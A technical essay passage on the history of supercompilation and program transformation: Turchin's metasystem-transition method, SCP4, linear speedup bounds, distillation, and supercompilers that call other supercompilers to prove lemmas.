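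Formulas with stars can describe the runs only if the program's calls do not nest. Turchin argued that this restriction does not reduce generality, because flat Refal can define a universal Turing machine and therefore express any program. But rewriting a nested program in flat Refal requires storing its unfinished calls as data, which may make the useful patterns harder to find.

### Two loops become one in three rounds

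Splitting off passes from G alone, and then from H alone, returns the original program. To merge the loops, Turchin split off a pass from each at the same time. That gives four cases, depending on whether each loop runs at least once or not at all.

In the case where both run, the remainder looks almost like the original formula, except that G has already written one b and H has already read one. The supercompiler generalizes these differences into variables. The first round ends with a program whose main part is

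```
start:  written, read and output are empty
loop:   remove an a from the input
        add a b to written, a b to read and a c to output
exit:   if the input is empty and written = read, return output
```

(The names are descriptive and not Turchin's.) The two loops are now one, since the program adds a c to the output as soon as it removes an a from the input. But it also counts the same b's twice and compares the counts at the end. It has two other loops that can never finish successfully, one for runs in which G makes more passes than H and one for the reverse. The program is non-deterministic, because removing an a can lead into the main loop or one of the useless ones, and no rule determines which. Turchin admitted that at first sight it looks much worse than the original.

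For the second round, he wrote the runs of this new program as a formula and supercompiled Int again. This time he split off passes from the right, because the comparison that fails comes last. For each useless loop, the supercompiler produces a graph with loops but no exit. No run can finish there, so the supercompiler can delete the branch.

Working backwards also removes the two counts, but it introduces something else. At the exit the input must be empty. One pass earlier it must have been a, and two passes earlier aa. The resulting program builds up these strings and compares them with the actual input:

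```
start:  guess and output are empty
loop:   add an a to guess and a c to output
exit:   if guess = input, return output
```

It is still non-deterministic because the loop can continue at any point, even after the guess has become too long. An ordinary machine could run it by comparing the two strings after every pass, but that takes time proportional to n² for n letters.

The third round again works from the right. If the input has to equal a guess that begins with an a, the input itself must begin with an a, so the new program can check and remove one letter per pass instead of comparing whole strings:

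```
<F e.x>          = <G ([]) e.x>

<G (e.y) a e.x>  = <G (e.y c) e.x>
<G (e.y) []>     = e.y
```

This is the program Turchin wanted. For n letters it takes n + 2 steps, whereas the original takes 2n + 3.

The third round can speed up other programs much more. Turchin considered one that builds its guess from both a's and b's and adds the opposite letter to the output each time. Trying all 2ⁿ guesses of length n takes exponential time. The same method turns this into a program that reads each letter of the input once and takes time proportional to n. But this huge speedup is relative to a very poor way of running the non-deterministic program, which a programmer would hardly have started from.

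Turchin did all of this by hand. His group had not yet connected its supercompiler to an interpreter of this kind, and he did not formally define the strategy for choosing which loops to split and from which end. The derivation therefore shows that the permitted moves can produce the efficient program, but not that a machine would find them. He was confident that a program following his two principles would be easy to write, but conceded that only writing it would prove this. *Programs Transformation with Metasystem Transitions* (Nemytykh and Pinchuk, 1996) followed his paper with experiments on a supercompiler.

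### Running a function backwards

The same method can invert a function, that is, find the input that produces a given output. Turchin took only the part of the program that changes a's into b's. He required the output at the end of each run to equal a given string #y, and split off passes from the right so that this requirement would clash with the steps that build the output. The supercompiled program removes b's from the end of #y, adds an a to its result for each one, and stops when #y is empty.

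If G can start with something already in y, the inverse has several answers. For the output bb, the letters could all have been in y at the start, or G could have written one or both of them:

| y at the start | Input x |
|---|---|
| bb | empty |
| b | a |
| empty | aa |

Turchin's method gives a non-deterministic program that can return any of these pairs. He noted that Romanenko had developed a similar way of inverting Refal programs through an interpreter. According to Turchin, the main difference was that he immediately applied a supercompiler to the interpreter.

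The same interpreter handles both loop merging and function inversion, which counts in the method's favour because the two tasks seem unrelated. Both improvements depend on analyzing a computation in a different order from the one in which it runs. A supercompiler that always moves forward in time cannot do this when it works on F directly. When it works on Int interpreting F, it still moves forward through the steps of Int, but Int can go backwards through the steps of F.

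### Repetition with and without a change of level

The three rounds use the same technique, yet each improves on the program from the round before. Turchin contrasted this with most optimization methods, which are idempotent, meaning that applying them twice gives essentially the same result as applying them once. He stated that direct supercompilation is idempotent too. For example, the program with G and H is the result of direct supercompilation, and another direct pass would return the same program.

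Turchin attributed the difference to the change of level. Direct supercompilation turns F into another version of F, and a second pass does the same kind of work on the same function. In the 1993 method, each round begins by turning the latest program into data for Int, so the supercompiler analyzes a new function each time, one that works on the runs of the previous program.

This explanation is incomplete, because a change of level was not enough in Turchin's own example. When Int was in place but only one loop was split at a time, the result was the original program. The gains also depended on choosing suitable loops and a suitable direction, which was left for both loops in the first round and right in the later rounds.

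A fourth round would bring no further gains. The final program is a single loop with the same form as G, and Turchin had already derived in a warm-up example that his method returns such a loop unchanged.

After each round, Turchin changed the metavariables back into ordinary variables, which returned the new program to the lowest level. Every round therefore uses the same three levels: the program, the interpreter and the supercompiler. He acknowledged that this reduced a potentially infinite stairway to three levels.

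### Would a second interpreter help?

Int is also a function, so nothing prevents someone from placing another interpreter above it:

```
Scp > Int2 > Int1 > F > D
```

Turchin called the value of this an intriguing question and left it open. The first interpreter had greatly increased the power of the method, so treating Int1 as a new F might increase it again. But he attributed his success to a "clever" version of Int, and placing the same Int over itself might add nothing. He still thought each step towards greater power might require only writing out the next formula, with no new programs. If that failed, he expected that people could improve the interpreter at each level. Int2, for example, would work only on Int1, and its design could take advantage of that.

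A machine could climb the stairway by itself if the formula is enough. But if every level needs a cleverer interpreter, people have to supply the improvements, and the stairway only gives them a convenient place to add them.

The failed attempt to merge the loops one at a time favours the second answer, since the attempt had the right formula and gained nothing. This isn't conclusive, because Int2 would instead analyze the runs of Int1, which are themselves ways of analyzing F, and might find a shortcut through them. Turchin said this was hard to check by hand. Even his two-loop example, with one interpreter, took several pages of formulas.

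### What it means to supercompile a supercompiler

The purpose of a supercompiler, according to the introductory web page *The Concept of Supercompilation*, is to simplify a source program, which can be any program in a language it accepts. Most supercompilers have never processed their own text. A common description of a supercompiler, as a compiler that makes itself faster by compiling its own code, is wrong about both its purpose and the effect of self-application.

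Suppose, though, that a supercompiler s can process its own text, and that someone gives it that text with none of the input known. Call the result t:

⟦s⟧ s = t

Since t is equivalent to s, it gives the same output as s for any program on which s finishes. It might do so faster. But if t then processes the original supercompiler, the result is t again:

⟦t⟧ s = ⟦s⟧ s = t

Using t to process its own text doesn't help much either:

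⟦t⟧ t = ⟦s⟧ t = ⟦s⟧(⟦s⟧ s)

This amounts to supercompiling s twice. If direct supercompilation is idempotent, as Turchin said, the result is essentially t. So the supercompiler might become faster once, but it would not produce better programs. That would require changing its strategy, which equivalence rules out.

Self-application in the Futamura projections serves a different purpose, which is to produce compilers.

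### The self-applicable supercompiler of 1996

Self-applicable specializers had existed for more than ten years when Nemytykh, Pinchuk and Turchin presented their model at a seminar in Germany in February 1996. They blamed the delay in making a supercompiler self-applicable on the more intricate logic of supercompilation.

Experience with Mix helps explain why this is such an obstacle. Mix kept its generated compilers small by relying on binding-time marks, which a supercompiler doesn't have. A supercompiler determines whether to fold, stop or generalize by comparing each new configuration with earlier ones, and these configurations depend on the program it is processing. When one copy of the supercompiler transforms another, the outer copy does not have that program, so it cannot predict the results of the comparisons and may have to generate code for every possible outcome.

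The model's input language was flat Refal, the restricted form that the 1993 method required. A configuration in a flat program is one call with its arguments, so the supercompiler never has to compare stacks of unfinished calls or decide where to cut them. The supercompiler itself also had to be written in flat Refal so that it could take its own text as input.

Its developers also replaced ordinary driving with the transformation of pattern-matching graphs, which break the sentences of a program into elementary tests and assignments. Turchin's 1993 paper illustrates this with a program that sets x to ab and then tests whether x begins with a. The supercompiler can delete the test and set x to b. If x is unknown, the test stays as a condition in the new program. Driving then consists of a few kinds of small graph operations, which should be easier for an outer supercompiler to process than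 the matching of complete Refal patterns.

The most distinctive device was the metasystem jump. A supercompiler normally simulates a program by manipulating its encoded text, which is much slower than running it. When a call contained no unknowns, the model could jump down a level, let the Refal machine compute the call directly, and continue with the result.

The machine completes the addition `<+ (01) 011>`, for example, in three steps. If simulating a step takes ten steps at the level above, an outer supercompiler simulating an inner one that simulates the addition needs 300. A jump brings the number back to about three, plus the steps needed to decode the call and encode the answer. Jumps save more steps with every level, so they are especially useful in self-application. But a direct run has no whistle, so if a call without unknowns never finishes, neither does the supercompiler.

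The tests of the model were small. In *"Supercompilation" vs. a "supercompiler"* (2008), an online discussion that Romanenko started, Nemytykh described them as "a number of simple experiments on self-application". Such experiments can show that a supercompiler is able to process its own text, which had been in doubt, but not that the results are useful in practice. Mix had already produced practically useful results from self-application a decade earlier.

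### SCP4

Turchin's group called the self-applicable supercompiler SCP3. Its successor, SCP4, appeared in 1999. Nemytykh was its main developer, and Turchin initiated and supported the work. SCP4 is written in Refal-5, a full programming language, and accepts programs in the same language. According to *The Supercompiler SCP4* (Nemytykh 2003), it has about 19,500 lines of commented source code, compared with 533 lines for the part of Mix that specializes. The languages and counting methods differ, but the numbers give some idea of how much more code a supercompiler has to process than Mix does when applied to itself.

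Nemytykh considered SCP4's main innovation to be an analysis that runs while the supercompiler is still building its graph. When part of the graph is complete, SCP4 looks for properties that hold throughout that part and uses them to simplify it. One such property is the shape of a function's results, which he called its output format.

The 2008 discussion gives an example with numbers built from Zero and Succ, where Succ(y) stands for y + 1:

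```
add(Zero, y)     = y
add(Succ(x), y)  = Succ(add(x, y))
```

If the second argument of `add` is Succ(y), the result must also begin with Succ, whatever x is. SCP4 can move this Succ outside the call:

```
go(x, Succ(y)) = Succ(add(x, y))
```

A function waiting for the result can now see that it isn't Zero without waiting for the addition.

Nemytykh also ran SCP4 on a program that appends an item A to a list and then searches for the last item. The original program goes through the whole list, but the residual program reads only the beginning and returns A, so its running time doesn't depend on the list's length.

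The faster program may also return A for a malformed list on which the original would have failed. Geoff Hamilton of Dublin City University objected that an optimizer should preserve failures as well as answers, since users may rely on the failures or need them to find mistakes. Nemytykh replied that programs should be optimized after debugging, when their behavior on unintended inputs no longer matters. Romanenko drew a more useful distinction between speeding up a program, where extra answers are acceptable, and proving something about it, where a fact about the new program may not be true of the old one.

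SCP4 also made it possible to supercompile an interpreter automatically. Nemytykh's 2003 account cites a 2002 report he wrote with A. V. Korlyukov on supercompiling double interpretation, where one interpreter runs another. This has the form of Turchin's chain with Int1 and Int2. But if both interpreters are ordinary, a supercompiler can at most remove them, which would not answer Turchin's question about greater power.

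In *Verifying Programs via Intermediate Interpretation* (2017), Lisitsa and Nemytykh later applied SCP4 to an ordinary interpreter for part of SCP4's input language, to check properties of the interpreted programs. This interpreter looks up a function, tries its patterns in order, records the values of the variables and evaluates the right side. A single step of the interpreted program takes many steps of the interpreter, and some of the configurations along the way look alike. If the whistle blows at that point, the supercompiler could generalize away parts of the program text, which would leave much of the interpreter in the result.

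SCP4 avoids this by combining Turchin's test on unfinished calls with a form of homeomorphic embedding. Lisitsa and Nemytykh proved that, for a large class of interpreted programs, this combination prevents generalization and folding between non-transient configurations within one interpreted step. They assumed that neither operation had occurred earlier in the process.

Their experiments also qualify Turchin's unproved statement that repeating supercompilation gives essentially the same result. For some programs, one pass was not enough to prove the property they wanted, and they had to supercompile the residual program again. A real supercompiler sometimes generalizes too early, and a second pass over a simpler program may avoid this. The effect is still much smaller than the successive improvements in Turchin's three rounds.

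Although SCP4 could read the language it was written in, Nemytykh wrote in 2008 that it was "not currently self-applicable". His closest attempt was to have SCP4 supercompile its own driving algorithm. From the result he concluded that self-application could not produce well-optimized programs without output formats. Driving is the more predictable part of a supercompiler. Applying SCP4 to its complete text would also involve the code that compares and generalizes configurations, and Nemytykh reported no such run in his 2003 account or his later remarks.

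## How much faster a transformed program can be, 1990s to 2021

The compiled programs and merged loops described so far run about two to forty times as fast as the originals. In the early 1990s researchers began to ask whether such speedups could keep growing as the input grows. They proved that this is impossible with partial evaluation or a basic form of supercompilation. Later methods do produce speedups that grow with the input on some programs.

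Let p be a program with a known input s and an unknown input d, and let r be the residual program for s. The speedup on d is

speedup = (time of p on s and d) / (time of r on d)

Researchers call a speedup linear if, for each fixed s, the old running time is at most a constant multiple of the new one, however large d becomes. A superlinear speedup has no such bound.

Suppose a program takes ten steps for each item in a list, and nine of those steps depend only on s. Specialization can make it ten times as fast, whether the list has a hundred items or a million. If the program instead takes 1,000 steps on s at the start and then one step for each item, the speedup shrinks as the list grows. The specialized program is eleven times as fast for 100 items, twice as fast for 1,000, and only 0.1 percent faster for a million.

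### Why the gain has a ceiling

Neil Jones asked whether a specializer restricted to basic techniques could ever achieve a superlinear speedup. Such a specializer computes whatever depends only on known values, follows jumps whose destination it knows, and makes separate copies of the code for different known values. Lars Ole Andersen and Carsten Gomard proved in 1992 that for flow-chart programs it cannot. The argument is short:

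1. Suppose that specializing p to s takes K steps and then stops.
2. Take an ordinary run of p on s and any d. Mark each step as static if the specializer can do it in advance, and as dynamic if it has to leave it for the residual program.
3. At most K − 1 static steps can occur in a row. The specializer has to carry out every step of such a stretch itself, and it is no faster than an ordinary run, so a longer stretch would have kept it busy for more than K steps.
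4. The run therefore has at most K − 1 static steps for each dynamic one. Removing all of them makes it at most K times faster.

K depends on p and s but not on d, so the speedup is linear. In practice K is far larger than the actual speedup. If specialization takes a million steps, the theorem only rules out speedups of more than a million times.

The theorem also applies when p is itself a specializer. In the second Futamura projection, the known input is an interpreter and the unknown input is the program to be compiled. For any one interpreter, the generated compiler can therefore be at most a constant factor faster than specializing the interpreter directly, however long the source program is. Jones and his co-authors measured such a factor, 9.7, for their flow-chart specializer. The third projection is bounded for the same reason.

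Sørensen proved a similar result for deforestation and positive supercompilation in his 1994 thesis. Sørensen and colleagues note that the constant may depend on the expression from which the transformation starts. The argument relies on the supercompiler's graph being finite. In any finite graph there is a longest stretch of original steps that a single residual step can replace, and its length is the same for every input. In the graph for Turchin's two-pass program, for example, one trip around the loop covers two steps of the original program, one for each pass, and the residual program does the same work in one step. For n letters, the original takes 2n + 3 steps and the residual program takes n + 1, which is a speedup of 2.09 for 10 letters and 2.001 for 1,000.

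### A constant that depends on the pattern

The string-matching test seems at first to contradict the bound, because people often describe a success as turning a quadratic-time program into a linear-time one, which sounds like a superlinear speedup. Futamura brought the problem to a 1987 workshop on partial evaluation. He had needed a stronger method to turn a naive search program into the Knuth-Morris-Pratt algorithm, and he asked Jones's group in Copenhagen whether their method could do it.

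When the naive program searches for the pattern AAAB in a text of 1,000 A's, it matches three A's, fails at the B, and starts again one letter along. It makes four comparisons at each of the first 997 positions and three at the next, where the text runs out, for a total of 3,991.

The specialized program needs one comparison for each of the first three letters and two for each of the other 997, for a total of 3 + 2 × 997 = 1,997. When one of those later letters is not B, the program checks whether it is A. If it is, the last three letters are all A's, so the program can compare the next letter with B straight away.

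The same calculation for a longer pattern and a longer text, again consisting only of A's, gives:

| Pattern | Letters in the text | Naive program | Specialized program | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 A's and a B | 1,000 | 3,991 | 1,997 | 2.0 |
| 3 A's and a B | 10,000 | 39,991 | 19,997 | 2.0 |
| 19 A's and a B | 1,000 | 19,639 | 1,981 | 9.9 |
| 19 A's and a B | 10,000 | 199,639 | 19,981 | 10.0 |

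The speedup grows with the length of the pattern and hardly changes with the length of the text. The bound allows this because the pattern is the known input. For any one pattern, the naive program's running time is already proportional to the length of the text, and it becomes quadratic only if the pattern and the text grow together.

For Sørensen and colleagues, a transformer passes the test only if the number of steps its specialized programs take per letter of text stays within one fixed limit, whatever the pattern.

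Passing the test in this sense does not require exactly the same comparisons as the published algorithm. In *On Obtaining Knuth, Morris, and Pratt's String Matcher by Partial Evaluation*, Ager, Danvy and Rohde (2002) gave the first formal proof that partial evaluation can reproduce the algorithm's precise behaviour. They started from a search program already rewritten to suit a partial evaluator. They also proved that, under mild conditions, the specialized program's size is proportional to the pattern's length.

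An extra interpreter can take the place of such rewriting. In 1994 Glück and Jesper Jørgensen placed an interpreter between an ordinary partial evaluator and the naive search program, and the partial evaluator then produced the efficient search. Their interpreter tracked what each comparison had revealed about the text, which the partial evaluator cannot do alone. The extra level, arranged as in Turchin's 1993 method, clearly helped, but Glück and Jørgensen had to design the tracking and put it into the interpreter.

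An interpreter might provide a way around the bound, because the bound limits the residual program's speedup over the interpreter's run, not over a direct run of the original program. An interpreter that stores and reuses results may run some programs superlinearly faster than they would run directly. A specializer could preserve that gain, although it would come from the interpreter's design rather than from specialization.

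### Removing whole calls

The proofs depend on the transformer removing a limited number of steps at a time. They no longer apply if it can remove an entire function call, since the number of steps in a call may grow with the input. A transformer can do this by discarding a call whose result the program never uses, or by keeping only one of two identical calls.

Hamilton (2021), in *The Next 700 Program Transformers*, gives an extreme example of the second kind, which he takes from Glück, Klimov and Nepeivoda. The program starts with f(x, x):

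```
f(0, y)    = y
f(x+1, y)  = f(f(x, x), f(x, x))
```

The two arguments on the right are the same call, but the program computes it twice, and each of those calls contains two more. If a supercompiler notices the repetition during generalization, it can produce

```
g(0)    = 0
g(x+1)  = g(g(x))
```

For an input of n, the original program makes 3 × 2ⁿ − 2 calls and the new one makes 2n + 1. When n is 20, that is 3,145,726 calls against 41. Hamilton proves that exponential speedups in his framework always require merging of this kind. This example only ever returns 0, and he has found very few useful programs that speed up this much, since a programmer who knows a much better solution is unlikely to write such an inefficient one.

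Sørensen's bound therefore applies to positive supercompilation without such merging. Glück and Sørensen later added a generalization method that does merge equal parts, so the bound does not fully cover their supercompiler. For example, the method generalizes d(b, b) and d(a(b), a(b)) to d(x, x).

### Distillation

Many program transformations with superlinear speedups had been published long before this. According to Jones's *Superlinear speedup (Work in Progress)* (2012), they all seemed to need a "Eureka step", in which someone recognizes a property of the problem that the program does not use. Such steps have proved very hard to automate. In 2007 Hamilton presented distillation, a development of supercompilation that can sometimes do without them.

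His main example is the reversal of a list. The obvious program reverses everything after the first element and then puts the first element at the end:

```
nrev([])          = []
nrev(x:xs)        = append(nrev(xs), [x])

append([], ys)    = ys
append(x:xs, ys)  = x : append(xs, ys)
```

Every call to `append` from `nrev` copies all the elements reversed so far. For n elements the program makes (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 calls, which is 501,501 for a list of 1,000. A better program builds up the reversed list in a second argument:

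```
qrev(xs)       = rev(xs, [])

rev([], ys)    = ys
rev(x:xs, ys)  = rev(xs, x:ys)
```

This takes n + 2 calls, or 1,002 for the same list. The speedup is (n + 1)/2, which grows with the list.

A person can get from the first program to the second by using the associative law, which states that append(append(a, b), c) equals append(a, append(b, c)). Positive supercompilation makes no improvement at all. If the list begins with y and then x, driving produces

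```
append(nrev(xs), [y])
append(append(nrev(xs), [x]), [y])
```

where xs stands each time for the elements not yet examined. Every further element adds another `append`, so the whistle blows, and generalization separates the calls that the supercompiler would have needed to combine.

Distillation supercompiles expressions before comparing them, and then compares the resulting process trees, which describe what the expressions do. With zs for a list that is not yet known, supercompilation gives:

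| Expression | Result of supercompiling it |
|---|---|
| append(zs, [y]) | a loop that copies zs and then adds y |
| append(append(zs, [x]), [y]) | a loop that copies zs and then adds x and y |

The original expressions have different numbers of calls, but the two loops differ only in how they end, so distillation can replace the ending with a variable and keep the loop. This variable becomes the second argument of `rev`. In the double `append`, supercompilation saved one trip through zs. Distillation saves a trip through a list at every call of `nrev`, so the total saving grows faster than the length of the list being reversed.

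Repeating ordinary supercompilation cannot match this. If one application makes a program at most three times faster and another at most five times, the two together make it at most fifteen times faster, which is still a constant factor. In the 2008 discussion that Romanenko started, Hamilton argued that distillation achieves more than repeated supercompilation because it performs a metasystem transition, in which the graphs of configurations become objects of further analysis. The list example supports his argument. Turchin had likewise attributed the gains in his three rounds to a change of level, but he had derived them by hand. Hamilton describes Turchin's method as an earlier attempt to go beyond supercompilation that could also achieve superlinear speedups. But it had no automatic procedure, and its strategies might never finish.

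### A hierarchy of transformers

If distillation uses supercompilation to prepare its comparisons, another transformer can use distillation in the same way. Hamilton defined a whole series like this in 2021:

| Level | Transformer | Greatest possible speedup for input of size n |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | leaves the program as it is | none |
| 1 | positive supercompilation | a constant |
| 2 | distillation | proportional to n |
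| 3 | compares trees produced by level 2 | proportional to n² |
| k | compares trees produced by level k − 1 | proportional to nᵏ⁻¹ |

The limits assume that the transformer does not merge equal calls. Sørensen gives the argument for level 1, and Hamilton argues by induction that each higher level can multiply the limit of the level below by n. He also proves that the transformer always finishes at every level. The proof again uses Kruskal's theorem, but applies it to process trees instead of expressions. Each level produces a finite tree and therefore uses finitely many functions, so the theorem also holds for the level above.

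Hamilton's work is one of the closest matches in the field to Turchin's stairway. A single definition produces each level from the one before, and the limit on the speedup rises with each level. Hamilton also avoids encodings of encodings by turning each tree back into an ordinary program before moving to the next level.

However, Hamilton reports that few programs improve beyond level 2 in practice. He explains that programmers are unlikely to write programs inefficient enough to allow a speedup greater than n. The limits in the table are only upper bounds, and his worked example, list reversal, needs nothing above level 2. A machine could keep building new levels without people's help, but few programs would benefit from them.

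Jones wrote in 2012 that it was not yet clear when and why distillation, a level 2 method, produced its large speedups. It had sped up list reversal and turned the exponential-time program for Fibonacci numbers into a linear-time one. But the distillation algorithm was very complex and worked on a language in which functions can take other functions as arguments. Jones and Hamilton therefore looked for its core in much simpler programs, and found that even ordinary flow charts allow superlinear speedups.

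Their most natural example computes 1! + 2! + … + n!. The obvious program calculates each factorial from scratch, which takes 4,950 multiplications for n = 100. A better one multiplies the previous factorial by the next number and needs only 99. The improvement comes from sharing work between passes of a loop, which Andersen and Gomard's specializer never does, so it doesn't contradict their theorem. Jones hoped ordinary compilers could eventually use principles like this.

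### The 2008 exchange about Refal

Hamilton observed in 2008 that SCP4 could also turn the quadratic list reversal into the linear one, but he attributed the gain to Refal's associative pattern matching and not to supercompilation itself. In Refal, the string `a b c` is the same expression whether a program first joined a to b or b to c. The associative law is thus part of the data, and a supercompiler can benefit from it without deriving it. In most other functional languages, concatenation is an ordinary function like `append`, and someone would have to supply the law. Because Refal complicates the comparison in this way, Hamilton preferred to compare distillation with the positive supercompiler.

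Nemytykh mentioned two further reasons why SCP4 sometimes achieves superlinear speedups: it analyzes output formats, and Turchin's kind of supercompilation allows the new program to accept inputs on which the old one failed. For example, a program might read a whole list to check its form and then return it unchanged. If the new program must fail on the same malformed lists, it has to keep the loop that checks them. Otherwise it can return its input at once, which reduces linear time to constant time.

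A distilled program has to finish on exactly the same inputs as the original, so distillation keeps such loops. SCP4 had reduced the program that appends A to a list and then searches for the last item to constant time. When Hamilton distilled the same program, the result was faster than the original but still went through the whole list.

Whether supercompilation can beat the linear bound thus depends partly on what counts as supercompilation. *Can a supercompiler produce a superlinear improvement?*, an online discussion, includes a remark that a supercompiler as a piece of software trivially can, because its developer can add any other technique to it. I think it is right to distinguish the software from the technique, because the bound applies to a particular set of operations. Each way past the bound adds an operation or a property of the language, or loosens the requirement of equivalence.

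### Why no optimizer is perfect

Some limits apply whatever techniques a transformer uses. Suppose a program opt returned the fastest equivalent of every program. For any program p and input d, we can write a program q that ignores its own input, runs p on d, and then returns 0.

- If p finishes on d, then q is equivalent to a program that returns 0 immediately, so opt(q) has to do so too.
- If p never finishes on d, then q never returns anything, and neither does opt(q).

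Running opt(q) for a moment would therefore show whether p finishes on d. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every p and d, so opt cannot exist.

No program opt can always return the smallest equivalent of its input q, for much the same reason. Only finitely many programs are as short as the shortest one that always returns 0, so someone could list the ones among them that always return 0. Checking whether opt(q) is on that list would then show whether q always returns 0, which no program can determine for every q.

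Neither argument depends on how opt works, so a tower of supercompilers of any height cannot be a perfect optimizer either. An optimizer could still do extremely well on the programs people actually write. Jones optimality, for example, is attainable because it only requires a specializer to remove the overhead of interpretation.

A further difficulty, according to Klimov, is that there is no notion of a "most optimized program" for transformation algorithms to approach. One program may be faster on short inputs and another on long ones. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some problems have no best program even when only long inputs count, because every program that solves them has an alternative that is much faster on all but finitely many inputs.

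### Work that moves into the transformer

The speedups above count only the finished program's running time, so a transformer can increase them by doing more of the work during transformation. Given all the input, it can run the whole program and output one that merely returns the answer. The speedup may be enormous, but this saves work only if someone needs the answer more than once.

The string-matching algorithm of Knuth, Morris and Pratt prepares for a search in time proportional to the length of the pattern. From 1989 on, partial evaluators could produce search programs that ran equally fast, but for 15 years nobody knew how to make them produce those programs in time proportional to the length of the pattern. *Fast Partial Evaluation of Pattern Matching in Strings* solved this problem by rewriting the search program so that its calculations on the pattern could share results, and by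 extending the partial evaluator to store those results.

In the AAAB example, specialization saves about two comparisons per letter of text. If producing the specialized program takes as long as a million comparisons, specialization saves time overall only after about 500,000 letters.

Supercompilers can take much longer. Klimov names this as the first obstacle to an optimizer that works at the push of a button. Programmers expect an optimizing compiler's running time to grow roughly in proportion to program size, but supercompilation time grows much faster.

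*Solving SAT via Positive Supercompilation* (Hirrolot, 2024) took this transfer of work to its extreme. Satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of determining whether some choice of true and false for the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. Hirrolot wrote a ten-line program that takes a value for each variable and tests the variables to calculate whether the formula is true for those values. The program does not search for values that make the formula true.

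Hirrolot then supercompiled this program with the formula known and the variables unknown. Each branch that driving creates fixes the value of one variable x, so any later test of x in that branch disappears, along with the code that it would have skipped. For the formula "x and not x", the residual program is

```
g(T) = F
g(F) = F
```

where T is true and F is false. There is no T on the right, so no value of x satisfies the formula. In general, a formula is satisfiable exactly when a T is left among the results of the residual program.

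For a formula with 15 variables and 18 clauses, the supercompiler produced a residual program of 94 functions, in which a T remained in three places. The residual program is very fast, needing at most 15 tests for any of the 32,768 possible choices of values. But the supercompiler had already solved the problem by searching through the choices while building that program.

Hirrolot calls this probably the simplest and slowest SAT solver in history. The rule for "and" copies the rest of the formula into both branches of each test, so the code can grow exponentially. This growth comes from the encoding and does not show that satisfiability itself requires exponential time. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) gives a method for solving 3-SAT, a standard form of the problem, in less than exponential time.

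The example still links the running time of supercompilation to one of the main open questions in computer science. If a supercompiler could always remove every unreachable result from programs like Hirrolot's, in time bounded by a fixed power of their size, it could also solve satisfiability within such a bound. The same would then be true of every problem whose solutions are easy to check. P versus NP is the question of whether any algorithm can do this.

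## Supercompilers that call supercompilers and check programs, 2000s to 2020

Supercompilation can prove facts about a program without anyone running the residual program. If a program contains the word False and its residual program does not, the original program never returns False. During the 2000s several researchers began to use supercompilers for such proofs. Some checked models of computer hardware. Others had one supercompiler prove facts that another needed for its transformations, which tests Turchin's ideas more directly because one level then controls another.

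### Proving that two expressions are equivalent

A supercompiler can prove two expressions equivalent by transforming both. If the residual programs are identical except for the names of variables and functions, the expressions always give the same result. For example, append(append(xs, ys), zs) and append(xs, append(ys, zs)) both become

```
h([], ys, zs)    = append(ys, zs)
h(x:xs, ys, zs)  = x : h(xs, ys, zs)
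```

This proves the associative law, so a supercompiler can confirm a law that it never applies while driving. If the two residual programs differ, the comparison is inconclusive, because equivalent programs can have different texts.

Klyuchnikov and Romanenko credit the idea to Alexei Lisitsa and Matt Webster, who used it in 2008 to detect computer viruses that rewrite their own code. The proof is valid only if the supercompiler preserves equivalence exactly. SCP4 may output a program that returns answers where the original fails, so Lisitsa and Webster had to use only programs that always finish and work on finite data. Ilya Klyuchnikov's supercompiler HOSC, which works on a lazy functional language, preserves failures and nontermination, so it does not need this restriction.

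### A lemma in place of a generalization

Klyuchnikov and Sergei Romanenko, both at the Keldysh Institute in Moscow, used such proofs to avoid generalization. Their main example from 2010 doubles a number and tests whether the result is even:

```
even(0)         = True
even(x+1)       = odd(x)

odd(0)          = False
odd(x+1)        = even(x)

double(0, y)    = y
double(x+1, y)  = double(x, y+2)
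```

The expression to transform is even(double(x, 0)), which is True for every x. If x is 0, driving gives True. If x is n + 1, it gives even(double(n, 2)), with the call to `even` already under way. The whistle blows, because this configuration resembles the first but is not a case of it. HOSC on its own replaces the 0 and the 2 with a variable y and produces a program that starts with f(x, 0):

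```
f(0, y)    = g(y)
f(x+1, y)  = f(x, y+2)

g(0)       = True
g(1)       = False
g(y+2)     = g(y)
```

In an actual run y is always even, but the generalized configuration allows any number, so the line with False has to stay.

Suppose the supercompiler could use the fact that even(double(n, 2)) equals even(double(n, 0)). The second expression is the starting configuration under another variable name, so it folds at once:

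```
f(0)    = True
f(x+1)  = f(x)
```

False has disappeared, which proves that doubling a number always gives an even one.

Klyuchnikov and Romanenko's algorithm obtains such facts, or lemmas, from a second supercompiler. When the whistle blows, the upper supercompiler generates candidate expressions and calls the lower one to check whether any of them is equivalent to the current configuration. If one is, the upper supercompiler replaces the configuration with it and continues driving. Otherwise it generalizes as usual. Both supercompilers can be the same program, which takes its level as an extra input. At level 0 the program works like an ordinary supercompiler, and at level n it calls itself at level n − 1.

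They called this higher-level supercompilation and presented it as a metasystem transition. The upper copy runs the lower one as a subroutine and uses only its output. Unlike in the Futamura projections, no copy transforms the text of another, so the method avoids the main difficulty of self-application.

### Why the replacement must also be an improvement

Turchin's definition of a finished graph forbids loops that contain no real step, but replacing an expression with an equivalent one can bring them back. For example, let id(x) = x. Driving id(x) gives x. If a supercompiler then replaces x with the equivalent id(x) and folds, it outputs id(x) = id(x), because the replacement undid the only real step that driving had taken.

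David Sands proved in 1996 that the transformation stays correct if the new expression e′ is both equivalent to the old expression e and an improvement on it. An expression e′ improves e if, in every program where e leads to an answer, e′ also leads to an answer with no more function calls. This condition rules out replacing x with id(x), which needs one more call.

Klyuchnikov and Romanenko's second example shows the condition at work. It starts from or(even(m), odd(m)), which is always True because every number is even or odd. After two steps, driving reaches the configuration

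```
if even(n) then True else odd(n+2)
```

and the whistle blows. Generalization would give the second n a variable of its own, and False would stay in the program. The first equivalent expression that the search finds is or(even(n), odd(n)), but neither of the two improves the other:

| n | Calls for the configuration | Calls for or(even(n), odd(n)) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 6 | 5 |

The upper supercompiler therefore rejects this lemma. Folding would have been harmless here, but the equation alone cannot guarantee that. The supercompiler then tries a lemma that replaces odd(n+2) with odd(n). This lemma passes the test and removes False.

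The lower supercompiler can check for improvement with little extra work. It puts a star into the residual program wherever driving carried out a function call. If erasing some stars from one expression's residual program gives the residual program of another, then the second expression never needs more calls than the first.

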